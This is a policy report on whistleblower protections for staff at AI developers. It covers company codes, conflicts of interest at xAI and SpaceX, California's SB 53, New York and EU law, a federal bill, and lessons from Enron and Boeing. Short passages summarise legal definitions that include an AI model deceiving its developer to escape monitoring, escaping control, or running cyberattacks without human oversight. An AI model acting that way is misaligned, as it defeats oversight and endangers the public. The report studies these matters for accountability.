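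Suppose an engineer at Google wants another month to repeat a safety test that gave unclear results, and launching without it would be legal. Google's code of conduct ends with a call for staff to speak up about anything they think isn't right, which includes her concern. But its ban on retaliation covers only reports of possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. She would be best protected if she could cite a requirement in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, assuming Google treats the framework as company policy.

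Google's survey answers suggest broader protection. They earned full marks for covering reports of poor risk management, which includes pressure to release a model despite worrying risks. If Google's internal rules do protect such reports, publishing the relevant paragraph would have little downside and would let an engineer check whether she would be protected before she spoke up.

Meta's code also describes reporting channels and bans retaliation, but it refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that isn't public. Meta told the institute that it was writing a separate procedure for AI. Staff will be able to use it to report breaches of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, as well as any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An unclear test result might not fit either category. The reports will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer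 and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer presumably wants Meta's models to launch on time, so it would be better if complaints about a launch could go to an independent director.

Meta's treatment of one former executive may matter more to staff than the wording of its code. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote it, based on a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute gave Meta a score of 0 on whether it exempts safety reports from such agreements.

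An employee's concern about an AI product has tested Microsoft's code. In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's image generator, Copilot Designer. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, he reported that it was producing harmful content, including sexualised violence and images of minors, and alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to warn the public. Jones said he had first raised the problem inside Microsoft in December 2023 and the company had referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

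Microsoft replied publicly that it had robust internal channels for such concerns and encouraged Jones to use them. It later blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. Jones had wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. The company was willing to hear his concern but did not withdraw the product. Microsoft's records of how it handled his first report are not public, so outsiders have mainly his account. Annual totals of whistleblowing reports would help only if Microsoft separated concerns about AI products from the rest and gave their outcomes.

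### Elon Musk's companies and xAI

Sam Altman owns parts of companies that do business with OpenAI, whereas Elon Musk runs companies that do business with each other. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX, where Musk was chief executive and chairman, bought xAI, where he was a shareholder, director and officer. xAI already included the social network X. SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, has a note on the merger in its related-person disclosures, which includes the date but not who approved the deal for either company.

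The prospectus does list continuing deals with Musk's other companies and with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that SpaceX director Antonio Gracias founded and runs. These are the main ones:

| Deal | Insider's interest | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI leases computing equipment from Valor | Gracias runs Valor | $885 million | $1.9 billion |
| xAI buys goods and services from Tesla | Musk runs Tesla and owns about 20 per cent of it | $506 million | $303 million, mostly for batteries |
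| SpaceX buys goods and services from Tesla | The same | $147 million | $4 million |
| SpaceX pays for Musk's security | Musk owns the security company | $4 million | $2 million |
| xAI rents property from Musk Industries | Musk owns the landlord | $2 million | $1 million |

The three Valor leases commit xAI to pay $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's description of these leases omitted the standard assurance that the terms were no worse than an unrelated party would have offered. SpaceX gave that assurance for its own purchases from Tesla but not for xAI's, so the assurance covered $147 million of the roughly $1.5 billion paid to Tesla and Valor in 2025. Investors therefore have less reason to rule out that xAI overpaid, though the omission doesn't show that it did.

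Musk's different stakes in Tesla and SpaceX give him an interest in the prices they charge each other. He owns about 40 per cent of SpaceX and 20 per cent of Tesla, leaving out options and restricted shares that have not vested. If Tesla overpaid SpaceX by $100 million, he would lose about $20 million as a Tesla shareholder and gain about $40 million as a SpaceX shareholder. The companies will have much larger sums to divide if their joint projects succeed. Electrek (2026) reported in May that they had not agreed on financial terms or a division of intellectual property for two of these projects, Terafab and Macrohard.

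SpaceX's rules for related-person transactions are mostly conventional. Its prospectus describes a written policy, to be adopted with the share offering, that would require the audit committee to review any such transaction above $120,000. Committee members with an interest in a transaction could not discuss it or vote on it, which is a strict form of recusal. However, SpaceX planned the policy after the merger had closed and the Valor leases were in place.

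The rules on competing interests are looser for Musk. SpaceX's *Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2026) lists running a competing business as an example of a conflict, but its examples are subject to the company's certificate of formation. In that certificate, SpaceX gives up its claim to certain business opportunities that come to Musk and some other directors. Musk might therefore be free to take a promising AI investment to Tesla without offering it to SpaceX first. SpaceX's prospectus also warns that his other businesses may compete with the company, in a passage quoted by The Verge Today (2026).

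Much depends on whether SpaceX's audit committee is willing to refuse Musk. He was due to hold 84.4 per cent of the votes after the offering, so ordinary shareholders cannot replace a committee that approves a bad deal. One member, Steve Jurvetson, has personal ties to Musk, according to Oxfam America's *Investor Brief SpaceX*. Another, Roelof Botha, joined the board as an independent director just after the listing, according to Reuters' *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026).

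Gracias is not on the audit committee, but SpaceX planned to put him on the committee that oversees executives' pay, including Musk's. It could do so because it is a controlled company. Gracias also sits on the boards of two other Musk companies, Neuralink and The Boring Company, according to Business Reporter. The firm he runs earns billions of dollars from a Musk company, so he would have reason to stay on good terms with Musk while overseeing his pay.

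Shareholders who object have few ways to act. SpaceX's bylaws bar class actions and send many disputes to arbitration, where other investors would learn less about the evidence. In its letter to SpaceX, CII (2026), an association of large investors, cited its principle that shareholders' votes should be proportional to their holdings.

These conflicts extend to decisions about AI because Musk's pay gives him a personal financial reason to expand AI computing, although he might well want to do so anyway. In March 2026, SpaceX replaced a share award he had received from xAI with 302 million restricted SpaceX shares. They vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market-value targets and builds data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

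An xAI engineer with a safety concern could use SpaceX's anonymous hotline. The company's code covers breaches of law or company policy and other "improper" activity, which could include hiding a test result but probably not an honest decision to launch early. SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026) makes the audit committee responsible for reviewing AI risk and overseeing how the company handles misconduct reports, so the directors who review Musk's deals would also hear about a serious problem with xAI's models.

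The engineer would also struggle to show that a launch broke xAI's own safety rules. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking the danger thresholds in xAI's safety framework to model release decisions. xAI has said its employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but an unclear test result would rarely be one.

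## Laws that require or protect reporting at AI companies

AI companies can rewrite their own reporting policies, but they cannot remove rights that a statute gives their employees. However, most whistleblower statutes cover only reports of lawbreaking, and many AI dangers involve none, as the "Right to Warn" letter complained.

Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting people who report a serious danger, whether or not it breaks a law. They can also turn safety rules into law, so that staff who report a broken rule are reporting a violation of the law. The main American example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), does some of both. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

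### Who has protection in California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Other companies have probably passed the computing threshold since then, but outsiders cannot easily check because companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model.

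The strongest rights belong to "covered employees", whom the statute defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to injury or loss of property. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring also count.

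It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security could qualify, because their job includes preventing the theft of model weights. On a narrower reading, only the team that deals with catastrophic risks would qualify. A court may have to decide, and until then an engineer on a product team can't be sure whether she qualifies.

California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report suspected lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53. SB 53 also protects reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but only for covered employees.

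### What staff can report

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 could give legal force to documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's RSP, to the extent that the companies include the rules from those documents in the frameworks they publish under the law. If a team skips a test that the published framework requires, the company may have broken California law even if no other law required the test. Any employee could then report the skipped test to the attorney general with legal protection.

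SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Suppose a manager records an unclear test result as a pass in the board's papers. If the published summary repeats the claim, an employee can report a breach, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith. If the error appears only in the board's papers, it is less clear that the law applies.

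Staff can also report a company that fails to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Companies can still weaken their frameworks without anyone's approval, though they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has the same weakness.

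Covered employees can go further and report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed every rule. But the definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

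- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

An OpenAI engineer who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could have argued that the break-in involved both a cyberattack without human oversight and a loss of control. She would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger could cause enough deaths, injuries or damage to meet the threshold. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would have protected her if she had given a government body such a warning.

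LawAI notes that the definition leaves out harms that build up through separate incidents, even if they could kill hundreds of people. It also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, whatever their scale. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if she had reasonable cause for her belief. But AI risks are new and hard to quantify, so cautious employees who can't tell whether a danger is large enough to qualify may stay silent.

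### Reporting channels and remedies

SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or outside assessors such as METR. The law bars developers from using contracts or policies to prevent protected disclosures, and requires them to tell covered employees about their rights.

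Large developers must run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously, and must give the person who reports monthly updates on the investigation and what the company has done. This is better than OpenAI's January 2026 policy, which promises people who raise safety concerns only a notice that the review has ended.

The company must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share them with an officer or director accused in the report, but this clause does not forbid it.

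SB 53 requires the channel to be "reasonable" without defining the word. LawAI warns that a company could put the channel under its own lawyers or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and identifying them would be fairly easy if only a small safety team could use the channel.

The remedies for retaliation are stronger. A covered employee dismissed after a protected report gets the same favourable burden of proof as under California's general whistleblower law. A court can grant her temporary relief before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. It must also consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from reporting. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. An employee who wins may recover her lawyers' fees.

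LawAI puts the maximum official fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. An employee's own lawsuit could cost the company much more.

From 2027, the attorney general must report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The reports will contain anonymous totals, so they should give a first official measure of how much employees use the law, though they will probably leave out concerns raised only inside companies.

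### How the bill became narrower

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who qualified for protection. Earlier drafts had covered contractors. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The statute's opening findings don't explain why contractors lost their protection. The California Legislature wrote there that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but protecting contractors at the largest developers would not have burdened smaller companies. LawAI offers one argument for protecting only a narrow group, that staff who handle catastrophic risks can probably judge them best and will make better-informed reports. This argument supports excluding marketing employees, but not contractors who test models for dangerous capabilities.

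Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that SB 53 defines covered employees too narrowly and lacks proper remedies and a proper time limit for claims. The criticism of the remedies is only partly fair, because SB 53 adds to the remedies in California's existing laws rather than replacing them. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* also finds the protections inadequate on paper, but argues that the state could fix much of the problem by interpreting them generously.

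### A risk evaluator and a contractor

Suppose two people at a large California developer test whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. One is an employee on the risk team, and the other is a freelance biologist on a three-month contract. Both find that the model sometimes gives expert-level help. Their manager still plans to launch it in ten days.

The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee. A biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people, so strong results would give her reasonable cause to report to the attorney general. If her results were unclear, she would be safer reporting a specific breach, such as the team's failure to run a repeat test that the company's framework requires.

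An employee might prefer to start with the anonymous channel, which requires only a good-faith belief that the danger is real. But LawAI points out that protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. If the company identified and dismissed her, she could lose her case even though she had used the channel correctly.

The evaluator might not receive her first monthly update until 20 days after the launch, and the directors might not see her report for almost three months. Going straight to the attorney general could be faster, but under SB 53 the attorney general can't order a delay and can only sue for a penalty if the company has broken the law. If it hasn't, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change its plans. SB 53 would therefore do more to protect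 the evaluator's job than to delay the launch.

The biologist has no protection under SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law, because both cover only employees. The company could end his contract the next day. A contractor who had worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that he was really an employee, but the biologist would find that much harder after only a few weeks. If the company were OpenAI, it would have promised in its policy to protect him from retaliation, but no whistleblower statute would support a claim.

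People who work for outside evaluation firms have a similar problem. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect these firms from retaliation, even when they help with a government investigation. A developer could stop hiring a firm that had spoken to the attorney general, which would probably make other firms less willing to do the same.

### New York and the European Union

The biologist would be better protected in New York, where the general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. According to LawAI, significant harm to a single person can be enough to qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

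The European Union mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, but it covers far more people than California does and outlaws more kinds of dangerous AI activity. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and relatives who might suffer because of a report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

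From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the Act. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including severe harm to public health or safety. A developer that knew of such a danger and did nothing would therefore probably be breaking the law. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously through an online tool run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

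Companies can also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps them show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Because these are examples, a signatory could argue that it meets the commitment in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

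EU members apply the directive through national laws, while many of the engineers who build the leading models work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but she would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer that dismissed her.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Congress has not passed whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers in private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. As Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

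Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes two broad kinds of problems that people could report. One is a security weakness that might let outsiders, including foreign entities, acquire AI technology. The other is a violation, meaning either a breach of federal law on AI or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

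The bill covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, a phrase that federal law has used for decades to protect government employees. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have never interpreted the phrase to require a catastrophe. The evaluator could therefore report the danger from the biological test without estimating whether it might hurt 40 people or 60, and the bill would protect the biologist too.

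The bill would also stop companies from using employment agreements or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away, according to Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*. Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) gives contracts like OpenAI's old exit agreements as a reason for the bill, because they discourage staff from going to the federal government, including Congress. However, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to give up the right to criticise OpenAI in public, which is broader than a right to inform Congress.

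Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and seek relief in federal court, including reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. If a company dismissed an engineer with a salary of $400,000 and she was out of work for 18 months, her double back pay would be $1.2 million. That would matter much more to most employers than California's $10,000 fine, though it might still be less than the equity she lost. Legal 500 says she would have six years to file a claim and that the bill offers no rewards for reporting.

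| Law | People protected | Dangers that break no law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Only catastrophic ones | In force |
| California's general law | All employees | Not protected | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific ones | In force |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Generally not protected, but the AI Act makes more dangers unlawful | In force for the AI Act |
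| Federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | Substantial and specific ones | Not passed |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has broad support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in favour of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

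In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress normally passes that bill, so the amendment may be the best chance of making the protections law. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If it passes without the amendment, supporters will probably have to reintroduce their separate bill after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and three of the original six sponsors are Democrats.

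### Proposals to override state law

Congress could also weaken existing protections. In September 2026, senators were discussing a bill that would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test products. But the proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

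A federal law could override SB 53, and the effect on staff would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode California's rules on managing catastrophic risk but left its employment law alone, the ban on retaliation would remain, but a company that broke its own safety framework would no longer be breaking California law. Employees outside the covered group would lose much of what they can now report, unless Congress created similar federal duties whose breach they could report instead.

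Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. The bill would require audits of AI developers and let a new commerce official license independent organisations to assess them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator's report could therefore lead to a delay, provided it reached the secretary in time and showed such a risk.

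According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. Even this version could cause arguments, because a federal law might be stricter than California's on audits but weaker on protecting staff. Employees would be safest if Congress stated explicitly that state whistleblower protections remain in force.

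### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Under the accord, companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, which SB 53 does not require. The California law requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but a company could comply by reporting that it used none. Companies can choose their own auditor under the accord, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the government license assessors. A company that broke its promise would face bad publicity and perhaps pressure from the White House, but no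 fine under the accord.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that such a system lets companies share only what they choose. Koch's main example is that OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers two days after the signing, though the reasons for the dismissals remain disputed.

SB 53 could make parts of the accord enforceable in California. A large developer that wrote its promise to use an outside auditor into its published framework would have to keep that promise or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it falsely claimed that an auditor had checked its handling of catastrophic risk, the attorney general could sue. An employee who knew the claim was false would be legally protected in reporting it, even if she did not work on safety.

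## Enron and Boeing: companies whose written rules failed

Enron and Boeing had the kinds of rules that AI companies now rely on, and investigators later examined in detail how those rules failed. Enron, an energy trader that had become the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, had a code of conduct that restricted conflicts of interest. Its board exempted the chief financial officer from that restriction in 1999, and the company went bankrupt in December 2001. Boeing had an ethics office and an audit committee, but no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety when two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

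### Enron's exception for Andrew Fastow

Enron's code barred employees from owning or managing a business that dealt with the company unless the chairman and chief executive decided that this would not harm Enron. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, twice asked for permission to run an investment partnership that would trade with Enron. Both times, management agreed and the board ratified the decision, which amounted to waiving the rule.

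*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) reconstructed what followed. All three were Enron directors, but Powers and Troubh had joined the board after the events. Winokur had chaired the finance committee that recommended the second partnership, so only Powers and Troubh judged the board's conduct. The three could not compel anyone to testify, and Fastow refused to answer most of their questions.

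The directors believed they were approving the first partnership, LJM1, for one deal, though LJM1 later made two more with Enron. Enron had paid $10 million for shares in an internet company that were worth about $300 million by May 1999, but it could not sell them before the end of the year. Fastow proposed that LJM1 set up an entity that would compensate Enron if the shares fell. Enron would fund the arrangement mainly with its own stock, and Fastow promised the board that he would not profit from any rise in that stock.

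The second partnership, LJM2, would buy assets that Enron wanted to sell. Fastow argued that he already knew the assets and could buy them faster and more cheaply than a stranger. Powers and Troubh accepted that this was a legitimate advantage. Enron did not have to sell to LJM2, so in theory an extra bidder could only help.

### Safeguards that nobody carried out properly

The directors discussed Fastow's conflict openly and kept adding safeguards. By February 2001 they had a long list, including those below.

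| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer approve every deal | Some deals never reached them; the accounting officer mainly checked that the right staff had signed |
| Jeffrey Skilling, the president, also approves every deal | His signature is missing from many approval sheets, and he said he would sign if the other two had |
| Enron's negotiators do not report to Fastow | In at least 13 deals they did |
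| Staff complete an approval sheet for each deal | The sheets came with the boxes already ticked, and some deals closed before staff had completed them |
| The audit committee reviews the deals every year, joined later by the finance committee | The reviews reportedly took 10 to 15 minutes |
| The compensation committee reviews Fastow's earnings from the partnerships | It apparently never did |

In their short reviews, the committees did not discuss the terms of individual deals or what Fastow gained from them. They did not press the accounting officer on why he believed the terms matched what unrelated parties would have agreed to. Enron's staff did not systematically look for other buyers, so the competition that was supposed to protect the company often didn't exist.

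Even a careful check of prices would have missed the worst problem. Near the end of two quarters in 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to the partnerships, then bought five of them back after the quarters had closed. In 2000 it arranged more deals to offset losses on its investments. These were again backed mainly by Enron's own stock, so when the investments and the stock fell together, the entities on the other side could not pay. Powers and colleagues believed that these deals inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

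Handwritten notes from the finance committee's May 2000 meeting suggest that someone told the directors the first of the new arrangements "does not transfer economic risk". A hedge that doesn't transfer risk gives no protection, so the directors should have asked what it was for. The first risk on a list they saw was "accounting scrutiny", but according to the same list, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had reviewed the deal.

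Enron's directors later said that others had misled them. John Duncan, who had chaired the executive committee, told Congress that asking more questions would not have prevented the collapse, according to CNNMoney (2002). The directors did lack some information. Fastow told the finance committee in May 2000 that LJM2 expected a yearly return of about 18 per cent, but five months later he gave the partnership's investors a figure of 51 per cent. In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss serious concerns about the partnerships, and a week later two of them apparently mentioned none of these concerns to the audit committee.

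The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) judged the board more harshly, finding that it had seen many signs of questionable practices and chosen to ignore them. Fastow's pay is the best evidence for this view, because the directors could have found out what he earned by asking for his tax records from the partnerships, without having to understand any complicated accounting.

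### What Fastow earned

Nobody on the board or in senior management asked Fastow how much he was making from the partnerships until October 2001, after newspapers had begun to write about them. He made at least $30 million, though directors had expected modest sums, in line with the three hours a week he said he spent on the work. Tax records suggest he made more. They show that his capital in the partnerships grew by more than $31 million over two years and that he received $18.7 million in 2000 alone. In one deal, his family foundation turned $25,000 into $4.5 million in about two months.

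Some witnesses thought it would have been intrusive to ask about Fastow's pay. Fastow gave Skilling a handwritten note, but it showed only that Fastow had more money in Enron than in the partnerships. Skilling took this as a sign that Fastow would put Enron first. Powers and colleagues rejected that reasoning, because one deal that favoured a partnership could earn Fastow far more than it cost him as an Enron shareholder.

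Enron's conflict policy failed first when the board granted Fastow a waiver, and again when the company reviewed his deals. Fastow had disclosed his basic conflict, and the board understood it. Powers and Troubh concluded that the need for so many controls was a reason to refuse permission. The Senate subcommittee went further and recommended that listed companies ban deals with any business that their senior staff own or run. Companies would lose the occasional good deal, but a ban would be much easier to enforce than a dozen safeguards that depend on busy executives.

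Disclosure failed with Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow. He managed and partly owned another partnership that dealt with Enron, apparently without the permission he needed. He and a friend received more than $10 million from a $125,000 investment. Kopper had repeatedly certified in writing that he complied with the code, most recently in September 2000. OpenAI also asks its directors and officers for a yearly confirmation, which will catch interests they have forgotten but won't stop anyone prepared to lie.

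Enron also disclosed the partnerships publicly, but its filings obscured the purpose of the deals and how much Fastow gained from them. Analysts and investors generally ignored his two roles while the stock market was rising.

### Two warnings inside Enron

In March 2000, Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, complained to Skilling. McMahon reported to Fastow but had to negotiate against him on Enron's behalf. He wrote in his notes for the meeting that he felt pressure to accept deals that were bad for Enron, and that resisting affected people's bonuses. Skilling recalled discussing only McMahon's pay. Skilling took no known action, and McMahon soon accepted a transfer. Neither man told the board, so the directors did not learn that one of their main safeguards was failing.

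Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, sent an anonymous one-page letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001, just after Skilling resigned as chief executive. She wrote that she was "incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She then identified herself, and Lay met her for about an hour on 22 August. He found the letter thoughtful and alarming, and promised an investigation.

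Lay and the general counsel gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's usual law firm, which had worked on some of the deals in question. Watkins objected. Lay and the general counsel recognised the drawback but thought a familiar firm would be faster, and they wanted only a preliminary review. They and the firm agreed that it would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals in detail.

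The firm's lawyers interviewed Watkins, two Andersen partners and eight Enron officers, most of them very senior, but no former employees. On 15 October they reported that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation, though they warned of "bad cosmetics" and a serious risk of lawsuits. The next day, Enron announced a $544 million charge from its dealings with LJM2, and less than seven weeks later it filed for bankruptcy.

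Watkins got some facts wrong, but Powers and colleagues found that her letter provided a road map to many of the real problems. They found those problems only by examining the deals closely and using independent accountants, two steps that Enron had excluded. Watkins had reached the most powerful person in the company within days, but Enron then chose poorly who would investigate and what they could look at.

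Nearly all of the deals were complete by August 2001, so her letter came too late to stop them. McMahon complained before the most damaging ones, when a rule sending any complaint about Fastow's partnerships straight to the audit committee might have done much more good.

### What Boeing's board monitored

From 2011 until August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. Its records on the MAX, from the start of the aircraft's development until regulators grounded it in March 2019, did not contain the word "safety", according to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

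Morgan Zurn, the Delaware judge in the case, took these facts from a shareholders' complaint and its supporting documents, not from a trial. Boeing also had an ethics chief who reported regularly to the audit committee, but those reports did not cover aircraft safety. The directors could therefore receive every report their rules required without learning anything about the MAX's design.

The 737 MAX tended to pitch upwards because of where its engines sat, so Boeing added software to push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes it wrongly forced the aircraft down. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors congressional investigators identified.

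Boeing staff had reported pressure before the crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets Boeing employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that 39 per cent of those who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show whether pressure caused a particular design mistake, but these employees' job was to withhold approval when something was wrong, so a board committee responsible for safety would have had good reason to ask for the results.

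### Between the two crashes

Boeing's directors had some time to act between the two crashes, which were less than five months apart. They first heard from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about a week after the Lion Air crash of October 2018. In late November they held an optional conference call. In February 2019 they decided to postpone any investigation of their own until regulators had completed theirs. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, came in March.

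The board had some reason to wait for the regulators, since crash investigators had the wreckage and the expertise, but it still had to decide whether Boeing should keep the MAX flying in the meantime. It had no safety committee and no engineers who reported to it, so it depended on management to tell it whether the aircraft was safe. The board created a permanent safety committee in August 2019, after the second crash.

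### The court ruling and the settlement

Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach of the oversight duty, so their suit could continue. They alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and that it ignored the warning from the first crash.

As Weil (2021) explained, the court inferred that if Boeing's documents contained no evidence of safety oversight, that oversight had not taken place. In their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the judge had seen only a partial record and said they were confident that a full one would help them. The parties settled, so no trial tested that claim.

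Under the settlement, which the Delaware Court of Chancery considered in *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsperson for employees who did certification work for the FAA. It also had to keep the chair and chief executive roles separate and report publicly on safety each year.

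These changes addressed the right weakness, since they gave the board more expertise and gave some of Boeing's most important staff another way to report. The directors probably learned less from the money, because they paid none of it themselves, and it went to the company. Zurn called the dead and their families the primary victims, but the lawsuit concerned the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors had lost.

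### The Speak Up channel and the safety committee

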